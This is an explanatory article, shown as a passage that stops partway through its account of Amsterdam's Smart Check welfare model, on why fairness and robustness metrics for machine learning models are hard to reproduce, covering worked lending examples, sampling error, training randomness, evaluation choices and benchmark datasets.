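# Reproducibility of fairness and robustness metrics in production machine learning

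## What do fairness and robustness metrics measure, and what does it mean to reproduce them?

Fairness and robustness metrics are numbers that describe a machine learning model beyond its overall accuracy. A fairness metric compares how a system treats or serves different groups of people, such as men and women who apply for the same loan. A robustness metric measures how well a model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those used to develop it, such as when a vision model trained on clear photographs is given foggy ones.

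The people who build, evaluate or run a machine learning system often compute its fairness and robustness metrics before release, on held-out test data. Managers, customers and regulators may then rely on those numbers for years. Reproducing a metric means obtaining the same number again, which can be as easy as rerunning a script on the same computer or as hard as finding the same result in a live system a year later.

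### Scores, thresholds and systems

Most fairness metrics describe classifiers, models that sort cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default". A classifier usually produces a score, and someone picks a threshold that turns the score into a decision. A lender might approve every applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is above 70%. If the lender raises the threshold to 80%, the model stays the same, but the lender approves fewer people and makes a different mix of mistakes, so most fairness metrics change too. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) that researchers who compare learning methods sometimes study scores without any threshold, while applications often need one to make decisions.

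To count the mistakes, an evaluator compares each decision with the true outcome and enters the counts in a small table, the confusion matrix. For a lender, with approval as the "positive" decision, it looks like this:

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Would default | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Nearly every fairness metric for classifiers is a ratio of these four counts, computed once per group and then compared.

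The model is only one part of a production system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as one that works on live data and whose outputs affect people, other software or an organization's decisions. The system includes data preparation, the model's computation, the servers that run it and the application where people use the result. Systems in which AI agents plan and call tools have a further layer. At the lender, the system includes the feed that supplies applicants' incomes, the threshold, and the loan officer who can overrule the recommendation. An error in data preparation can reach a working model undetected. Naveed and colleagues also note that a recommendation model can keep its accuracy in offline tests while outcomes for a protected group get worse.

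### Fairness metrics in a worked example

Suppose a lender uses a model to screen 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 600 would repay, and the model approves 510 of them, along with 60 of the 400 who would default. In group B, 200 would repay, and the model approves 170 of them, along with 45 of the 300 who would default.

| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
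| Base rate (share who would repay) | (TP + FN) / all | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate (share approved) | (TP + FP) / all | 57% | 43% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 15% | 15% |
| False discovery rate (share of approvals that default) | FP / (TP + FP) | 10.5% | 21% |

Three common fairness metrics follow from the table:

- Demographic parity difference = highest selection rate − lowest selection rate = 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14
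- Impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate = 0.43 / 0.57 = 0.75 for group B
- Equalized odds difference = the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and in false positive rate = 0

The lender therefore scores perfectly on one metric and poorly on the other two. An applicant who would repay has the same 85% chance of approval in either group. But group B still gets far fewer loans per applicant, and its loans default at twice the rate of the other group's.

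Readers need to check whether being "selected" is a good or bad outcome before interpreting an impact ratio. If it means being flagged for fraud rather than approved, for example, the disadvantaged group is the one with the highest rate.

The usual cutoff for the impact ratio is 0.8, from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Under the text of the guidelines it had in force (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally take a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The same paragraph allows exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Where the figures are "too small to be reliable", the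 agencies may look at results over a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere, which suggests that the drafters already doubted whether a single ratio would be reproducible.

The rule's legal footing weakened in 2026. In June the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal outcomes without proof of intent) are unconstitutional. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the selection guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act remains in force, and National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), written while the rescission was still a plan, explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it.

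The ratio is also used outside federal hiring law. New York City requires employers to publish it for certain automated hiring tools, and researchers use 0.8 as a rule of thumb in fields the guidelines never covered. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applies the 0.8 cutoff to data on courts, schools and lending, and treats a demographic parity difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. Narla presents both cutoffs as conventions, and neither marks a point at which harm begins.

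### Why the metrics cannot all agree

The lender's mixed result comes from arithmetic, and no amount of tuning will remove it while the groups' base rates differ. Take the selection rate first. With p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates is

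(p of A − p of B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

which is the demographic parity difference in the example. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. A model with equal TPR and FPR approves people who would default as readily as people who would repay, so it is useless to the lender.

The false discovery rate runs into the same obstacle. Among approved applicants, the number of defaulters for each repayer is

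FP / TP = ((1 − p) / p) × (FPR / TPR)

The last factor is 0.15 / 0.85 in both groups. The first is 0.67 in group A and 1.5 in group B, because fewer people in B would repay. Approved applicants therefore include about 12 defaulters per 100 repayers in group A and about 26 per 100 in group B.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a rearranged form of this equation to show that if a classifier has the same false discovery rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The paper responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The vendor, Northpointe,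 replied that among people labelled high-risk, about the same share went on to reoffend in both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides' figures were correct. In those records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so any threshold that satisfied Northpointe's criterion had to produce some imbalance in error rates.

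Suppose the lender adopts a better model for group B that still approves 170 people who would repay but only 20 who would default. B's false discovery rate falls to 10.5%, matching A's. But its false positive rate is now 6.7% against A's 15%, which violates equalized odds, and its impact ratio drops to 0.67. Even a perfect model would fail the four-fifths rule here. It would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60% of A and 40% of B, so its impact ratio would also be 0.67, lower than the original model's.

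Two evaluators can study the same system, compute their metrics correctly and reach opposite verdicts on its fairness. Their disagreement can be mistaken for a failed replication. To check whether a fairness result holds up, evaluators first need to know which metric, threshold and groups it used. Which metric to choose is a separate question, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

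The example also assumes the lender knows whether every applicant would repay, which no real lender does. A lender can calculate selection rates from just the decisions and the applicants' groups. A false discovery rate also requires repayment records for approved loans, which arrive months or years later. True and false positive rates depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which the lender can't observe because those applicants never got the loan. A research dataset can include an outcome for every row, but in live lending some of the table's cells stay empty or hold estimates.

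### Robustness metrics

"Robustness" has at least two meanings. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that researchers who study learning methods use it for how training copes with altered training data, such as outliers or records an attacker has planted. People who assess a model for a particular use tend to mean how the trained model responds to altered inputs. Production teams need the second meaning more often, and four kinds of metric cover most of it.

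Accuracy under natural shift is a model's accuracy on real data collected under different conditions from the original test set, such as at another hospital, in a later year, or with a different make of camera. Evaluators report either that accuracy or the drop from accuracy on the original test set. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use, and this metric tests the model on one such difference. It is the most realistic of the four metrics and the most expensive, because someone has to collect and label new data.

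Accuracy under artificial corruption takes much less work to measure. The evaluator uses software to add noise, blur or simulated fog to the existing test images at several strengths, then averages the model's accuracy over all the altered images. The original labels still apply, and anyone with the software can make the same images. The average depends on which corruptions are included, so a model can do well on all of them and still fail on images taken through a dirty lens.

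To measure accuracy under deliberate attack, evaluators assume an opponent who searches for the change most likely to cause an error, within a fixed limit on its size. Ideally, the metric is the share of test cases in which no permitted change causes an error. Checking every possible change is rarely practical, so evaluators run particular attacks and count the cases the model still gets right. The result is an upper bound on the ideal metric, so a stronger attack invented later can lower the score of an unchanged model.

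Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across a set of groups, which may be groups of people or of circumstances, such as night and day for a driving system. It is closely related to fairness metrics but can miss a disparity that they measure. The lender's model decides correctly for 850 of 1,000 people in A and 425 of 500 in B. Accuracy is 85% in each group, so worst-group accuracy is also 85% and shows no gap, although the impact ratio is 0.75. Accuracy counts a bad loan and a wrongly refused applicant equally, and it doesn't measure how many people in each group got a loan.

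### Repeatability, reliability and transfer

The easiest form of reproduction is repeatability, which means getting the same number again from the same code, data and model. When repeatability fails, someone can find and fix the cause. Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source library Fairlearn that alters a trained model's decisions by giving each group its own thresholds. Results differed between identical runs even though Narla had fixed the random seed, the starting value for a program's random choices, in every underlying classifier. ThresholdOptimizer was also making random choices, and the code had not set its seed. Once Narla set it in all 22 places, two consecutive full runs agreed on every metric.

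A reliable metric should also give a similar number with a new sample, a retrained model or an equally reasonable method of calculation. The same study reports a result that was repeatable but not reliable. A model trained on the COMPAS data had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the worst possible value, and a complete rerun in a fresh software environment gave 1.000 again. But the test set of 1,235 people included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The error rate for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%, and such values can determine the equalized odds difference because it measures the gap between the most extreme groups. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed only those eight people, the difference fell to 0.296.

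Larger groups reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The lender's impact ratio of 0.75 comes from 1,500 applicants. If they are a random sample of the people who might apply, the 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples) runs from about 0.67 to 0.85. That range includes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so the lender fails on this sample but could pass on another.

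Transfer is the hardest of the three to establish, because a test result has to hold where and when people use the system. Suppose a large employer of group A closes and the share of A's applicants who would repay drops from 60% to 50%, while the model's error rates stay the same. A's selection rate falls to 50%, the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and the lender now passes the four-fifths rule, although nobody in group B is better off. Staff can also change the ratio. If the employer stays open but loan officers refuse 20 of the 215 applicants the original model approves in B, the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.68, and no test of the model alone would detect the change. Similarly, a welfare model's fairness results in testing did not hold in its live pilot in Amsterdam.

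A transfer failure is easy to mistake for a reliability failure because in both cases the second number differs from the first, but the remedies are different. More test data from the same source narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't address a transfer failure caused by a closed factory or a skeptical loan officer.

Published research has often provided little evidence on either point. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 papers from leading language processing and computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Only 26 reported error bars or any other measure of variation. Practices may have improved since then, but many well-known models and methods come from that period. Hutchinson and colleagues consider it especially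 risky to assume that accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use when a system's outputs change the data it later receives.

### Whether the number was worth reproducing

A metric can be repeatable, reliable and stable in live use and still mislead if it lacks validity, meaning that it does not measure what its users think it measures. Hutchinson and colleagues use the social science term, construct validity, and separate it from the consequences of acting on a measurement, which they consider likely to matter more when someone is accountable for a deployed model.

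Narla's results for Lending Club, an online lender whose loan records are public, illustrate the problem. One model predicted default 2.78 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After ThresholdOptimizer adjusted the decisions, the ratio was 0.97, almost perfect parity. But the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the 20% who actually defaulted in the data. Narla cautions that the tool also changed what the decisions were optimizing for, so the fairness constraint may not account for the whole increase. The 0.97 is correct, and another analyst with the same code would get it too, but it doesn't show this increase, so anyone who saw only the ratio would conclude that the tool had relieved poorer borrowers of a large disadvantage.

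## Why can the same metric give different numbers for the same model?

A fairness metric can change because of an unset random seed, like the one Narla found. It can also change because the test set contains different people, someone has retrained the model, or another evaluator has made an equally reasonable choice about how to calculate the metric.

"The same model" also has two meanings. It can be one saved file, or the lender's default model, which the lender retrains every month with the same code and under the same name. People often keep relying on a fairness report after a retrained model has replaced the one it describes, so variation between training runs and variation between tests of a single file both matter to them.

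### Random choices in software

ThresholdOptimizer, the Fairlearn tool that Narla tested, makes random choices because a single threshold per group can't always meet a fairness target. Suppose the lender wants to approve exactly 50% of group B. A threshold of 0.70 approves 48%, and a threshold of 0.65 approves 54%. The tool can reach 50% by approving everyone above 0.70 and a random third of the applicants between the two thresholds. The same saved model can therefore approve an applicant with a score of 0.67 in one run and reject that applicant in the next.

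Fairlearn makes these draws after training, when it turns scores into decisions, so the classifier seeds Narla had fixed could not control them. Setting Fairlearn's own seed makes a test repeatable, but to show how much the metric depends on the draw, an evaluator has to run the calculation with several seeds and report the spread.

Earlier fairness research had a similar problem with its test sets. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code behind a widely cited comparison of fairness methods by Friedler and colleagues. The code split records into training and test sets without a fixed seed, so each run tested the methods on different people, and Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the results directly. Their own results varied by a similar amount when they left the models at default settings, and they suspect that a lack of tuning often caused the variation.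 The code also used the test set to choose settings for the fairness methods, which tends to make a method look better than it will perform on new data.

Results can vary slightly even with every seed set. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a graphics processor that adds the same numbers in a different order may produce a score of 0.6999999 instead of 0.7000001. This changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the two scores. One changed decision moves the selection rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 1,000, but by 14 points in a group of seven, like the Asian defendants in Narla's COMPAS test set.

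Changing the seed doesn't always change the metrics, though. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness corrections for vendor-controlled early warning systems, reports that every group metric for gender and residency was identical across 20 runs of the full pipeline, each with a different seed. The only measurable variation was in the false positive rate for the smallest age group, 778 people of unknown age, which varied by at most 0.005. The seed can't affect which group the correction helps, because that group is selected by counting records.

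### Sampling error and small groups

A new test set brings in different people, and the metric changes with them. Suppose a test set includes 40 qualified people in one group and 600 in another, and the model's true positive rate is really 85% in both. The measured rates will still differ by luck. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly the typical size of that luck, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 40 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 600) ≈ 0.058

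By the usual normal approximation, the measured gap will exceed 0.1 in about 9% of such test sets, although the true gap is zero.

Nearly all of this error comes from the small group. Adding an unlimited number of people to the large group would reduce the standard error only to 0.056. Raising the small group from 40 qualified people to 160 reduces it to 0.032, and gaps above 0.1 then almost never occur by chance. To get a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05, the evaluator needs about 290 qualified people in the small group. If 40% of that group's applicants would repay, as in the lender's group B, the evaluator needs more than 700 applicants from that group.

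Equalized odds difference takes the larger of two gaps, so random variation in either one can cause a false alarm, and repeated checks after release add more chances for one. Comparing many groups also inflates the measured gap, because a metric that subtracts the lowest rate from the highest uses the groups whose rates came out most extreme by chance. The table shows the average gap an evaluator would measure if every group had 100 qualified people and a true positive rate of exactly 85%.

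| Number of groups | True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.13 |

With ten groups, a model that treats everyone equally will on average fail to meet the 0.1 convention. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, most of them taken from fairness research and open-source toolkits. This bias can also mislead an evaluator about which attribute has the larger gap. If a model's performance varies equally by age and by language, but the data has 15 age groups and 40 languages, the language gap will tend to look larger.

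Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the group rates instead, because they can calculate how much of it comes from sampling:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose four groups of 100 qualified people have measured true positive rates of 80%, 84%, 86% and 90%. The observed variance is 0.00173, and the average squared standard error is 0.00126. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.00047. As a standard deviation, the spread between groups falls from about 4.2 percentage points to 2.2, so nearly half of the apparent spread was probably luck.

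The evaluator also needs a confidence interval, but the usual method, the bootstrap, makes the bias worse. The evaluator draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, recalculates the metric, and repeats this hundreds of times. Each resampled rate varies around the measured rate, which already varies around the true one, so each bootstrap result includes sampling noise twice. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each result.

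In 1,000 simulated trials with 100 groups and 5,000 people, where all groups truly had the same accuracy, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never included the correct answer of zero. The double-corrected intervals included it more than 99% of the time. The two methods also gave different results on Adult, a benchmark dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict who earns over $50,000. Ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate across race and age groups, while the double-corrected intervals included zero.

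When some groups are tiny, failing to rule out zero disparity is weak evidence of fairness because the test could easily miss a real one. The corrected variance also doesn't identify which group does worse. Evaluators can avoid the bias and the extra arithmetic by leaving out small groups, as Narla did in one check, but Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalize the people in them. The alternatives are to collect more data on those groups or to publish those groups' results with wide intervals.

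### Retraining the model

So far the model has stayed fixed. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined how individual people's classifications change when a developer retrains the model on slightly different data. They resampled the training records 101 times, trained a model on each version, and had all 101 models classify the same test cases. They repeated the procedure with ten different train/test splits.

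For each person they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two models trained this way agree about that person. If B models vote, with B₀ for one outcome and B₁ for the other,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The result is 1 if all 101 models agree and about 0.5 if they split 50 to 51. It drops below 0.7 once 19 models disagree with the majority. A high value doesn't mean that the models are right, since they can all make the same mistake.

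On the COMPAS data, using random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees), about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so whether the defendant was classified as likely to reoffend depended almost entirely on which of the 101 models the developer happened to keep. This was hard to see from the group metrics, because average differences in error rates between racial groups were small and the two groups had nearly identical levels of arbitrariness. On the Adult data, decisions were less arbitrary overall, but more arbitrary for men than for women.

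The experiment probably overstates how much a lender's results would vary from one month to the next. A resampled training set includes only about 63% of the original records, many of them repeated, while a monthly update may keep almost all of the originals.

Models can differ even when the training data stays the same. For *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained small neural networks on census data to predict income, running each experiment 50 times. A fairness metric based on true and false positive rates varied widely between runs, while overall performance barely changed. A neural network starts with random internal values, and training then goes through the records in random order, over many passes. The order caused nearly all of the variation. Fairness scores rose and fell together in runs that shared the same order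 but had different starting values, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 in runs that shared starting values but not the order.

The batches of records a model was trained on most recently have the strongest effect on its scores, especially for groups with few records. High-earning women were the rarest category in the data, and their predicted outcomes were almost twice as likely as those of any other category to change at least once late in training. Ganesh and colleagues also showed that a developer could shift accuracy from one group to another by reordering the records for a single final pass, with little effect on overall accuracy. A developer could use this to reduce or create a disparity.

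*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) finds the same problem in much larger models. It compares six training runs of a speech system built on a language model, identical except for the seed. For Black speakers, the group the system served worst, results varied 2.7 times as much between runs as the bootstrap interval from a single run would suggest. For 23 of 30 combinations of metric and demographic category, changing the seed made more difference than changing how much the system compressed its data. Black speakers remained the worst-served group at every compression level, so the direction of the disparity was more reliable than its size.

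An ordinary confidence interval doesn't capture this variation, even with more test data, because it describes only one trained model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) reports simulations in which intervals for a fitted model's own disparity were about right but often missed the disparity in the underlying population. Enlarging the test set while keeping the training set the same size sometimes made them miss it more often, because they narrowed around the wrong value. In *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), demographic parity and equalized odds varied widely across 10,000 classifiers, each trained on a fresh sample of 1,000 records.

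A team can measure how much retraining changes a metric by training the model several times, which takes little compute for a credit model but a lot for a large neural network. For the networks they studied, Ganesh and colleagues found that developers could instead train once, save the model after each of the later passes through the data, and calculate the metric for every saved version. The spread across these versions closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs. This method measures only the randomness of training, not the effect of using a different set of training records.

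### Are most benchmarks close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that most common fairness benchmarks are "close-to-fair" once researchers account for variation between models. On COMPAS, the average false positive rate across their logistic regression models was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. This gap of about two percentage points is far smaller than those in much of the earlier literature. They suggest that many papers reported large disparities because they examined only a handful of models, and that methods for removing those disparities were often unnecessary.

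Most fairness benchmarks have fewer than 25,000 records, so Cooper and colleagues also prepared US mortgage data with 244,107 applications from New York and 576,978 from Texas. They still found small gaps, which makes small samples a less likely explanation for the result.

The small average disparity that Cooper and colleagues found doesn't overturn ProPublica's findings about COMPAS. ProPublica studied the scores that the commercial tool had given to real defendants, whereas Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the same records. The tool could have had a large disparity even though the new models had a small one on average.

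The average can also hide gaps between groups in the individual models. If one model has a false positive rate eight points higher for group A and another has one eight points higher for group B, the average gap is zero, but the lender will use only one of them, and its applicants will face an eight-point gap. Cooper and colleagues report that their individual models had very different error rates by group, and they point out that no single model necessarily achieves the average.

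How they grouped people also matters. They compared white defendants with everyone else, while Narla kept the racial categories separate and found an equalized odds difference of 0.296 on COMPAS even after excluding the tiny groups. The two results come from different models and metrics, so they don't directly contradict each other, but combining several groups into one can average out disparities between them. Their claim is also only about error rates, so it doesn't rule out the gaps in selection rates that come from unequal base rates.

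The claim therefore holds for average error rates between two broad groups on the datasets tested, with Adult as one of two exceptions. It gives researchers good reason to distrust comparisons based on a few models. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular system in use treats people equally.

The same study offers a remedy for arbitrary decisions. A developer keeps all 101 models, combines their votes, and makes no automatic decision when their self-consistency falls below a chosen level, such as 0.75. On Adult, this reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The error rate fell from 17% to 8% among the people the system still classified, and would have been close to 40% among those it did not.

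But abstention would leave almost half of the COMPAS test cases undecided at the 0.75 level, and on Adult the system abstained more often for men. A second version of the method averages out some of the variation before it votes, so it abstains less, but its error rate on Adult was 14%. On the New York mortgage data, both versions made fewer errors for both Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants, but the gap between the two groups' error rates grew from 0.7 points to 1.1 with the first version and 2.2 with the second. Someone also has to decide the cases on which the system abstains. If the lender passes them to loan officers, the fairness of the whole system depends partly on the officers' decisions, which none of these figures include.

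### Choices made in evaluation

Two evaluators can get different numbers from the same saved model and the same decisions if they define groups differently. In the lender's example, 170 of the 200 people in group B who would repay get a loan, the same 85% as in group A. Suppose B combines two communities. In the larger one, 144 of the 160 people who would repay get a loan (90%), and in the smaller one, 26 of 40 do (65%). An evaluator who treats B as one group reports an equalized odds difference of 0, but one who separates the communities reports at least 0.25. The gap between the communities is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

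Multiverse analysis is a way to find out how much such choices matter. Psychologists developed it after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to fairness metrics. It works as follows:

1. The analyst lists the choices involved in building and testing the model, including those people usually make out of habit, such as dropping rare categories.
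2. For each choice, the analyst lists the plausible options.
3. A program combines every option with every other. Each combination is a "universe".
4. The program calculates the fairness metric in each universe.
5. The analyst examines the full range of scores and works out which choices account for most of the variation.

Simson and colleagues trained models to predict who has public health insurance in the US, using 61,440 combinations of options for nine design choices. They tested each model in 28 ways without changing any of its predictions. They varied whether to compare each racial group separately or the majority group with everyone else, whether to leave out certain groups, and whether to use the whole test set or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens.

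For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized odds differences were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8%, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0, the fairest possible score, under another.

Tiny groups probably account for much of this range. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a test limited to one city could include almost none of its members, making error rates of 0% or 100% likely. The range also depends on which options the analyst includes. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out groups, but they included that option because researchers do it. They studied only one prediction task and don't claim that the same choices will matter most elsewhere.

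Even so, the results show how easily someone could present an unfair model as fair. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. An evaluator who tries several sensible groupings and reports the one that makes the model look fairest does much the same thing, without altering the model or falsifying anything, and perhaps without intending to mislead.

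The choice of metric can also change the conclusion about a model's fairness. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) compared 30 metrics from fairness toolkits on seven datasets and found that they often disagreed. Many overlapped, however, and the 30 fell into ten clusters. The paper recommends deciding which kind of fairness matters and then reporting one metric from each relevant cluster. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) finds that conclusions also change with the decision threshold and the definition of groups. It proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to measure the inconsistency, though the index doesn't determine which metric to use.

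The simplest protection is to write down the metric, groups, threshold, exclusions and test population before anyone sees the results. An evaluator can then also publish the scores under the other reasonable options. This takes little computing for a finished model, since the 28 evaluations required no retraining. Studying the design choices takes more, though Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of the universes was enough to identify the most important ones. In their study, the split between training and test data had the most influence, though few people would consider it a fairness decision.

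*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of numerical computation and fairness audits, distinguishes retraining, which varies the model, from multiverse analysis, which varies the analyst's choices. A narrow range of results from one is no evidence of a narrow range from the other, so a thorough evaluation needs both.

### Problems in the benchmark datasets

Many fairness results rest on the same few datasets, whose faults affect any metric calculated from them. Adult records only whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, an arbitrary cutoff that affects how accurate predictions are for different groups. Schelter and colleagues found that country of origin in Adult was four times as likely to be missing for non-white people as for white people, so deleting incomplete records changes the racial makeup of the data. The COMPAS records come from a single Florida county, and the German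 Credit dataset has only 1,000 records.

Even without such faults, researchers can get different scores by preparing the same dataset in different ways. Narla accidentally ran the same law school records through two pipelines, one of which kept race among the model's inputs. The demographic parity difference was 0.351 in one pipeline and 0.342 in the other. After Fairlearn's correction, the values were 0.030 and 0.014, so a reader comparing the corrected values might conclude that one system was twice as fair.

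FairGround is meant to reduce these differences. It is a collection of 44 datasets with software that loads, cleans and divides them in a standard way. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Bias Begins with Data* and use it to compare seven methods for reducing unfairness. They tested the methods and an unmodified baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with five seeds and data divisions each, for 5,440 models in total.

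Demographic parity and equalized odds differences ranged from 0 to 1 across these models. Some of that range is noise from individual training runs, but the range is still a reason not to assume that the small gaps Cooper and colleagues found will appear in other datasets. The ranking of the seven methods also changed considerably from one combination to another, and none was consistently best. A company that picks a method because it performed best on Adult or COMPAS has little reason to expect the same result on its own data.

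Standard data preparation makes results easier to repeat, but it doesn't make the preparation choices correct. The experiments used FairGround's default of merging sensitive groups into a majority and a minority to suit all seven methods. This merging can hide the kind of disparity found inside the lender's group B. Users can keep the groups separate in the software, and Simson and colleagues present the defaults as a visible starting point rather than the right answer.

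In many of the 5,440 cases, the methods changed the score by 0.01 or less. That is less than the effect of changing one person's result in a group with 40 qualified people, which moves the true positive rate by 0.025.

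## Why does a fairness result change when a model goes live or moves to a new place?

In 2023, the city of Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check on live welfare applications. City staff had already tested the model for bias and corrected it. When they retested it, it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often. In the live pilot, however, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants.

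### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks doubtful enough to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit their home. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to do this first screening instead, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find real problems. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

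Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on applicants it had investigated only after someone became suspicious, so the training records were not typical of applications. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that tested the model, reports in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that more than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

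Lighthouse Reports used the original model's confusion matrices to compare four metrics for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A "positive" here is a flag, so a higher selection rate is worse for the group.

| Metric | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | (TP + FP) / all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that are wrong) | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
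| False positive share (share of the whole group wrongly flagged) | FP / all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (share of sound applications flagged) | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these metrics and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, the false discovery rate. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the conflict Chouldechova described applies, and no adjustment could have made all four metrics equal for both groups.

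The city chose false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. The metric is also practical, because once investigators have checked the flagged applications, the city can calculate it without knowing how many of the others had problems. But it divides by the whole group, including people whose applications did need investigating. A model that wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group would still flag 26% of the sound applications from Dutch people (base rate 47%) and 34% of those from non-Dutch people (base rate 60%).

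The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The 30% matches the false positive shares in the table (17.7 / 13.7 = 1.29), although Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls these shares "rates". Comparing false positive rates instead would give 70%.

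The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the Pulitzer Center reports. The two patterns may be connected. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigation on weaker grounds, a smaller share of those investigations would find a problem, and a model trained on the results would learn to associate traits common among Dutch applicants with sound applications. The implied base rates fit this explanation but don't prove it.

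To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to applications worth investigating from people with Western nationalities and to sound applications from people with non-Western nationalities, and less weight to the rest. When the city tested the retrained model, the false positive shares by nationality were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

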